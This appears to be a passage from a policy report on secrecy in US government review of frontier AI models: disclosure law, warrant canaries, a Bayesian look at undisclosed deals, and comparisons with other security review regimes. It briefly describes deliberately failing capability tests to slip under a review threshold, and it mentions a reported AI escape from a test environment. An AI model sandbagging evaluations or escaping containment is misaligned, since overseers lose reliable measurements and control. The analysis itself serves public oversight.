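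An agreement with the government could be too small to appear in Anthropic's prospectus. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. But a promise to keep a major model from foreign customers would affect the other 99%, and investors would want to know about it. According to a Reuters report relayed by Mint, the prospectus warns about the Pentagon dispute, the June export restrictions and the chance of similar measures in future. If Anthropic had already privately accepted such limits, presenting them only as a future risk could mislead investors. A voluntary 30-day preview that had little effect on its business would not raise the same problem.

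Lawyers have a strong reason to make a registration statement (Form S-1) complete, because investors who buy shares in the offering can sue if it omits important information that the law requires. The duty is weaker after the offering. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a company's silence can't support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading. An S-1 that shows no sign of an agreement is therefore stronger evidence that none exists than a quarterly report that shows no sign of one.

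Classified information is the main exception. The federal rule *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, published in the eCFR, bars it from securities filings. A company cannot decide for itself what is too secret to file. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, it must first show the material to the responsible agency and then submit the agency's written statement in its place. A classified contract should therefore leave a visible gap. The Code of Federal Regulations has a matching rule for the reports that listed companies file later.

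Another law excuses companies from certain bookkeeping duties when the head of a national-security agency, acting on the president's authority, directs them in writing to cooperate. The agency must send the intelligence committees a yearly summary of these directives, so Congress could learn of an arrangement that relied on one even if investors could not.

The drafts and regulatory correspondence behind a public offering can reveal as much as the final document. Companies must publish their confidential drafts at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a software vendor's guide. Anthropic submitted its first draft 11 days before the Commerce Department's letter, so comparing it with later drafts would show any changes in how the company described its dealings with the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission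 (SEC) also publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers, but no sooner than 20 working days after an offering takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. Someone would have to read all of this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that such documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate.

OpenAI's public offering could be the better test. The company has also filed a confidential draft, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), but does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). It will have to decide how to describe the request to limit GPT-5.6 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a secret order had caused the shelving, OpenAI would expose itself to shareholder lawsuits by blaming the test results in its prospectus.

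### Statements that lapse

Some companies regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. If they receive one, they remove the statement, and readers can infer that an order may have arrived.

Apple said in its first report on government requests, in November 2013, that it had never received an order for records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Later reports left this statement out. Many readers suspected that Apple had since received an order, but it may just have rewritten its report to fit new Justice Department rules from January 2014, which let companies report secret demands only in broad ranges. Reddit dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive wrote that he had been advised not to say anything "one way or the other".

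These statements were about demands for users' data. OpenAI's published counts of government requests are also about users' data, so they would not change if an official asked it to delay a model. A developer could more usefully state that no government had asked it to delay a model, exclude a customer or change a version in the past three months, apart from the cases it listed. Nothing in the June letter stopped Anthropic from announcing it the same day, so an order of that kind does not necessarily prevent a company from disclosing it. But a developer that had agreed to keep quiet could avoid ever publishing such a statement, and most companies without an arrangement would not publish one either.

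California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. They can redact passages to protect national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who report problems, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects them if they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not if they go to a newspaper.

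Such an employee might have nothing to report about a secret arrangement. If officials asked a developer to drop a foreign customer and the developer agreed, that could be legal and endanger no one. An employee who thought investors had been misled could go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. Government employees can take classified complaints to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but risk prosecution if they go to the press. So the legal channels for complaints mostly lead to people who may keep them private.

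Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence about dealings between AI companies and the government. The public knows what Emil Michael wrote in his memo about Anthropic, and in his friendly email to Amodei, because Anthropic sued. But the government can block evidence by claiming that it would reveal state secrets, and judges often let companies keep the documents they exchange during a lawsuit out of public view.

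The lawsuits accusing AI companies of jointly slowing development could help reveal an undisclosed arrangement with the government, because communications about launch dates are central to such a case. A developer might also produce evidence it would otherwise keep private, to show that it waited because the government asked and not because it had a deal with its rivals.

### What outsiders can see

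Anyone can observe when models come out, who gets them and how they behave. But these observations are hard to interpret, because companies have ordinary reasons for nearly everything an arrangement might cause.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model waits weeks for release | A shortage of computing power, a late fault or a planned marketing date | Did the company's other models wait as long? |
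| Only American organisations get access | They are existing customers and easier to vet | Does the company turn away well-qualified foreign applicants? |
| A launch skips an allied country | Local privacy or AI law | Did similar models launch there without trouble? |
| The same question gets an answer in one country and a refusal in another | Local law, or a trial of new filters on some users | Does the difference persist across many accounts for several weeks? |

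In late June 2026, foreign users of Mythos 5 knew they were shut out but not when they would get access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. They could not have worked out from access alone who had drawn up the list, because the pattern had looked much the same from outside in April, when Anthropic chose its own short list for Mythos Preview. Lutnick's letter showed who had drawn up the list for Mythos 5.

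The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 would also have looked like an ordinary staged launch if OpenAI had not explained it. Anthropic, by its own account, paused training for a month to protect itself against theft, but an outsider who noticed that a model was late might have suspected government involvement.

Signals are stronger evidence of an undisclosed arrangement when they are hard to explain by each company's separate circumstances. If three rivals all delayed their models, excluded the same countries and resumed on the same day, ordinary business reasons would be a much less likely explanation.

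### How much should a blank search change your mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. It works with odds, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a blank if the arrangement exists ÷ chance of a blank if it does not)

If there is no arrangement and we ignore false alarms, a search is certain to find nothing, so the second number in the brackets is 1.

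This illustrative example compares a written agreement known to 300 people with an oral understanding among five. It treats whether each exists as a separate question, with a starting probability of 20%. The chances of a leak are based on the higher of Grimes's two rates, and the other numbers are guesses.

| Search that comes up blank | Chance of finding the written agreement | Its probability afterwards | Chance of finding the oral understanding | Its probability afterwards |
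|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| FOIA request with a real search | 30% | 15% | 1% | 19.8% |
| Share-offering documents | 25% | 12% | 2% | 19.5% |
| A year without a leak | 7% | 11% | 0.1% | 19.5% |
| Evidence from a lawsuit | 40% | 7% | 5% | 18.7% |
| Subpoena and sworn testimony | 60% | 3% | 10% | 17.2% |

A written agreement has a 70% chance of escaping the first search, so finding nothing lowers its odds from 0.25 to 0.175, a probability of about 15%. After all five searches, a written agreement is unlikely, but an oral understanding is almost as likely as it was at the start.

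The final estimates also depend on the starting ones. Someone who began at 50% for each would end at about 10% for the written agreement and 45% for the oral understanding. That person and a sceptic could reasonably disagree about the oral understanding after seeing the same five blank results.

The table overstates how strongly failed searches count against the written agreement, because it treats the searches as independent. A single decision to classify the agreement could make several of them fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that officials have hidden the agreement from all five searches. Finding nothing in all five would then lower the probability that it exists from 20% to only about 12%.

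If the probability of an undisclosed arrangement starts at 20%, an agency's refusal to confirm or deny one leaves it at 20%, provided the agency would give that answer in either case. Outside signals, such as an unexplained delay, can raise it. If a delay is twice as likely with an arrangement as without one, observing it raises the probability from 20% to 33%. Two delays with the same cause should count as one piece of evidence.

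### Which disclosures would tell most?

Precise claims are the easiest to rule out. For example, the claim that BIS ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 specifies an office, a company and a month, so a sworn statement that BIS sent OpenAI no letter to that effect would nearly settle it. No search could rule out that some official has some understanding with some developer, or that a company is guessing what officials want.

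Three disclosures would narrow the possibilities most. One is the 28 messages about trusted partners. Even with every customer's name blacked out, they would show whether officials were commenting on the lists, approving them or removing names, and might reveal other terms.

Of the three, only sworn answers from the developers' chief executives and the officials they dealt with would be likely to expose an oral understanding. A committee would learn more by questioning the two sides separately, because their accounts would have to match.

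Finally, BIS could disclose how many letters it has sent to AI developers since June, without naming them or describing their models. If it had sent none, the June letter to Anthropic would be the only one of its kind so far, and a secret export order would not be a plausible explanation for a later delay.

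## How much of this needs to be secret?

Less of this needs to be secret than the government now withholds. Officials have good reasons to hide the content of their tests, and some reason to hide the exact threshold and the names of early users. They have much weaker reasons to hide the legal basis, the procedure and the yearly totals, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

### The case for secrecy

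A developer that knows the threshold can aim just below it. If the government covers any model that solves 20 of 40 hacking problems, a developer that wants to avoid review could train its model to fail a few of them, launch it with a score of 18, and restore the ability in an update a month later. A published test also loses its value even if nobody cheats, because copies of the problems end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

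The tests themselves are more sensitive. If the NSA checks whether a model can break into a particular power-station controller, an adversary who reads the test learns that the agency thinks the controller is vulnerable. A good test of whether a model can find unknown flaws might use one that the manufacturer hasn't discovered, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence among the government resources that no private company can replicate. Tests that draw on such intelligence would have to stay secret too.

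Publishing a list of trusted partners would show attackers which organizations have accounts to steal. If a local water company with a two-person security team has access to a withheld model, attackers could target it instead of OpenAI.

Companies also tell officials more when their rivals can't see the information. A developer that submits an unreleased model reveals its launch plans, its customers and weaknesses in its safeguards. Because the review is voluntary, a developer that feared publication could submit less or stop taking part. This argument covers more documents than the others, since it applies even to those that would be useless to an attacker.

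The administration has barely argued this case itself, beyond brief references to national security and the exemptions it claimed in the Protect Democracy lawsuit. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* says the strongest argument available to the administration is that disclosure could show adversaries what reviewers check. A Semafor columnist thinks the secrecy damages confidence but suspects that officials have little to hide yet, and compares today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. If he is right, officials may just not want to publish rules they expect to change.

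### The case for openness

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories range from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so their request is probably not a disguised demand for tougher or lighter rules.

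One of their arguments is that secrecy hurts competition. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Unless a developer knows that the review takes 30 days and requires a high-security environment, it can't plan or raise money for it, and may find out just before its launch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* says that officials have good intentions but have produced unclear rules and a loss of trust.

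Open-weight developers worry about being excluded. The framework reportedly leaves their models out, and Fortune found that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit one. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The exclusion could also help open-weight developers, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. For now the direct burden on small developers is probably light, because the review covers only the most capable closed models. The bigger danger for them is that banks and hospitals could start treating the review as a seal of approval that small developers can't get.

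Secrecy also keeps outside experts from finding mistakes. When UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, it disclosed that a misconfigured router had helped the models, so readers could discount the scores. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, a developer might lose a month of sales without anyone outside learning why. Rocco reports in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

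Allies have trouble planning. In October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A British ministry choosing software for the next five years can't tell whether its supplier's next model will reach Britain on launch day or months later.

Favouritism is the hardest problem to detect. Suppose two developers submit equally capable models, and one waits 13 days while the other, whose chief executive has just criticised the president, waits 60. A reporter could quickly spot the difference if officials published their criteria and dates, but without them each company knows only its own case. Favouritism is a plausible worry because one of the two courts in the Pentagon dispute found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

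Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Fortune (2026) that the decision not to publish was "baffling". He objected to "secret, voluntary rules", which are worse than rules that are only secret or only voluntary. A company can point to a published rule when it thinks officials have broken it, and can usually appeal against a compulsory one, but it can do neither when the rules are both secret and voluntary.

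### How each side can answer

Defenders of secrecy can reply that most of the excluded companies don't make models powerful enough to need review. Officials could brief a small developer when its models get close to that level, let outside experts with security clearances check the tests, and inform allies through diplomats. These are reasonable fixes for every problem except favouritism, because the officials suspected of it would also decide whom to brief.

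Supporters of publication can reply that a framework contains procedural details as well as test content. The Next Web argues that an attacker gains little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. The present secrecy also does little to stop the companies best placed to game the rules, which are the large developers that officials briefed in August. Most of the people who cannot read the framework have no model to submit. This argument is weaker for the classified threshold, which even the large developers may not have seen.

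Supporters of publication can also partly answer the concern about business secrets, since a regulator can keep a company's submission private while publishing the rules for handling it, as drug regulators do. But publishing every decision would reveal some of what the company had told officials, so individual decisions need more protection than the rules.

### What needs secrecy, part by part

| Part of the system | Does it need secrecy? | What officials could publish |
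|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No | The laws they rely on and their reading of them |
| Procedure | No | Who reviews a model, for how long, and how a company can object |
| Threshold | Partly | A description in words, without the passing score |
| Test content | Yes | The kinds of ability they test |
| User list | For a time | The criteria and the number of users at once, and most names later |
| Individual decisions | For a time | What they asked for and why, once the model is out |
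| Totals | Rarely | Yearly counts of reviews, delays and rejected users |

Disclosing the government's legal argument wouldn't help anyone hack a power station. Officials can reasonably keep their lawyers' drafts private, but a developer needs to know which law would apply if it refused to take part. The procedure doesn't need much secrecy either. CNA reported that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December for the companies that signed its accord, so it can evidently publish this kind of detail.

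It is less clear whether the threshold needs to be secret. OpenAI publishes its "Critical" threshold for hacking as a description of what a model can do, without the test problems. The government could publish a similar description and keep the score secret. Developers would then know roughly where the line was, though a developer whose model was near it would still have to ask the government.

Officials could publish the criteria for trusted partners without revealing who the partners are. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes a proposal for published criteria and independent assessment. The partners' names become less sensitive once everyone can use the model, because a partner's account no longer gives an attacker access that others lack. The names stay sensitive for partners that keep a version with fewer safeguards,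 such as Mythos 5.

Two of the most important individual decisions are already public. OpenAI announced the request to limit GPT-5.6, and Lutnick posted about lifting the controls on Anthropic's models. Neither disclosure is known to have caused harm.

Publishing totals would usually be safe, but there are so few frontier developers that people can sometimes work out which company a total refers to. If officials reported one delayed model between July and September, and only one company had missed a launch in that period, everybody would know which company it was. A yearly count would reduce this problem without removing it.

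### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt in Congress to put frontier AI under published rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A new Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules after public comment.

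Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended use, restrictions and risk assessment results. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish their safety plans and a yearly outside audit. The largest would hire a licensed assessor, which would report to the government at least every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

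Obernolte and Trahan accept much of the case for secrecy. Their proposal would let a developer black out trade secrets or national-security information if it said what kind of material it had removed and why, and gave the government the full text. Developers would report serious incidents confidentially, normally within 72 hours. From 2028, the Commerce Department would send Congress and the president a yearly summary that named no companies. PolicyRisk, a bill-summary site, says the assessors' reports would also be exempt from FOIA.

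The sponsors nevertheless want more disclosure than the White House does. Trahan told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

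The bill would reveal more about companies than about their dealings with officials. Its transparency section wouldn't require the White House to publish the framework, the partner lists or its requests for delay. A developer would have to disclose general restrictions on a model and could not knowingly mislead readers about them. It would therefore probably have to mention a limited launch, but not who had asked for it. It could also postpone its public report while a model was in confidential use for security reasons. If the GPT-5.6 preview had met that condition, the bill would have allowed OpenAI to publish nothing until the general release.

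The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill. The original would have barred states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers, but her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its sponsors must start again. The new Democratic majorities may help Trahan then, but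 Trump could veto the bill.

### Systems that publish the rules and hide the cases

The US government already runs several security systems in which the public can read the rules but not the files. Three of them show the benefits and limits of publishing rules and totals.

#### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It must keep companies' filings confidential, but its powers and deadlines are public. It normally has 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The president must announce any decision to block a deal. A yearly report gives the number of cases by country and industry. In 2023 companies filed 233 full notices, and the committee investigated 128.

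The deadlines are not strict, because a company can restart the clock by withdrawing its notice and filing again. Companies withdrew 57 notices in 2023 and refiled most of them. The committee has also treated companies unfairly. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and officials had not shown it their evidence. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Yearly totals also can't show whether a single decision was political. President Biden was accused of making a political decision in January 2025, when he blocked a Japanese company's purchase of U.S. Steel. President Trump allowed the purchase on new terms five months later.

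A similar system for AI models would set a public timetable for the whole wait until general release, not just the government's 30 days. Officials would have to announce any outright refusal and show the developer their unclassified evidence. Under such a system, Anthropic would have received more on 12 June than a phone call and a letter that gave no basis for the restrictions.

#### The surveillance court

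The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists, usually after hearing only from the government. Before Edward Snowden's leaks, the law and the yearly number of applications had long been public, but the court's interpretation of the law was secret. For 2012 the government reported 212 applications for business records. The figure was accurate but badly misleading, because the court had decided that a single order could cover the call records of millions of people.

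In 2015 Congress told the government to publish the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's important legal opinions as far as security allowed, and provided for outside lawyers to argue in cases that raise new legal questions. Individual cases could still go wrong. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved.

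If this system applied to AI, officials would have to publish their answers to questions such as whether a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. An outside lawyer could argue for the customers who stood to lose access. The statistics would have to include the number of people affected as well as the number of orders, because a single order, the June letter to Anthropic, took away a model that had reached hundreds of millions of users.

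#### Decisions about software flaws

When a US agency finds an unknown software flaw, officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying and law enforcement. The rules for this, known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, were mostly secret until a lawsuit forced the government to release a redacted version in 2015. In 2017 the White House published a full charter that names the agencies involved, lists what they must weigh and sets deadlines, though the flaws stay secret.

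The best-known failure came before the charter. The NSA had kept a Windows flaw secret for years, hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attack of May 2017 used that tool to disrupt British hospitals and many other victims. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not reveal how many it kept secret. The process can also exclude flaws covered by confidentiality agreements with private companies, so an agency that buys a hacking tool may never have to submit the flaw that the tool exploits.

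This is the closest model for AI because officials weigh the same two interests, defence and spying, and can explain how they do so without describing any particular case. A charter for frontier models could name the agencies that vote, list acceptable reasons for a delay and require officials to reconsider each restriction every few weeks. It would need a stricter rule on private agreements, because otherwise a developer and an agency could avoid the process by signing one.

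All three systems mainly count formal steps such as filings, applications and submissions. A version for AI would also have to count informal requests. Officials limited the launch of GPT-5.6 by asking, so a report that counted only orders would have left that out.
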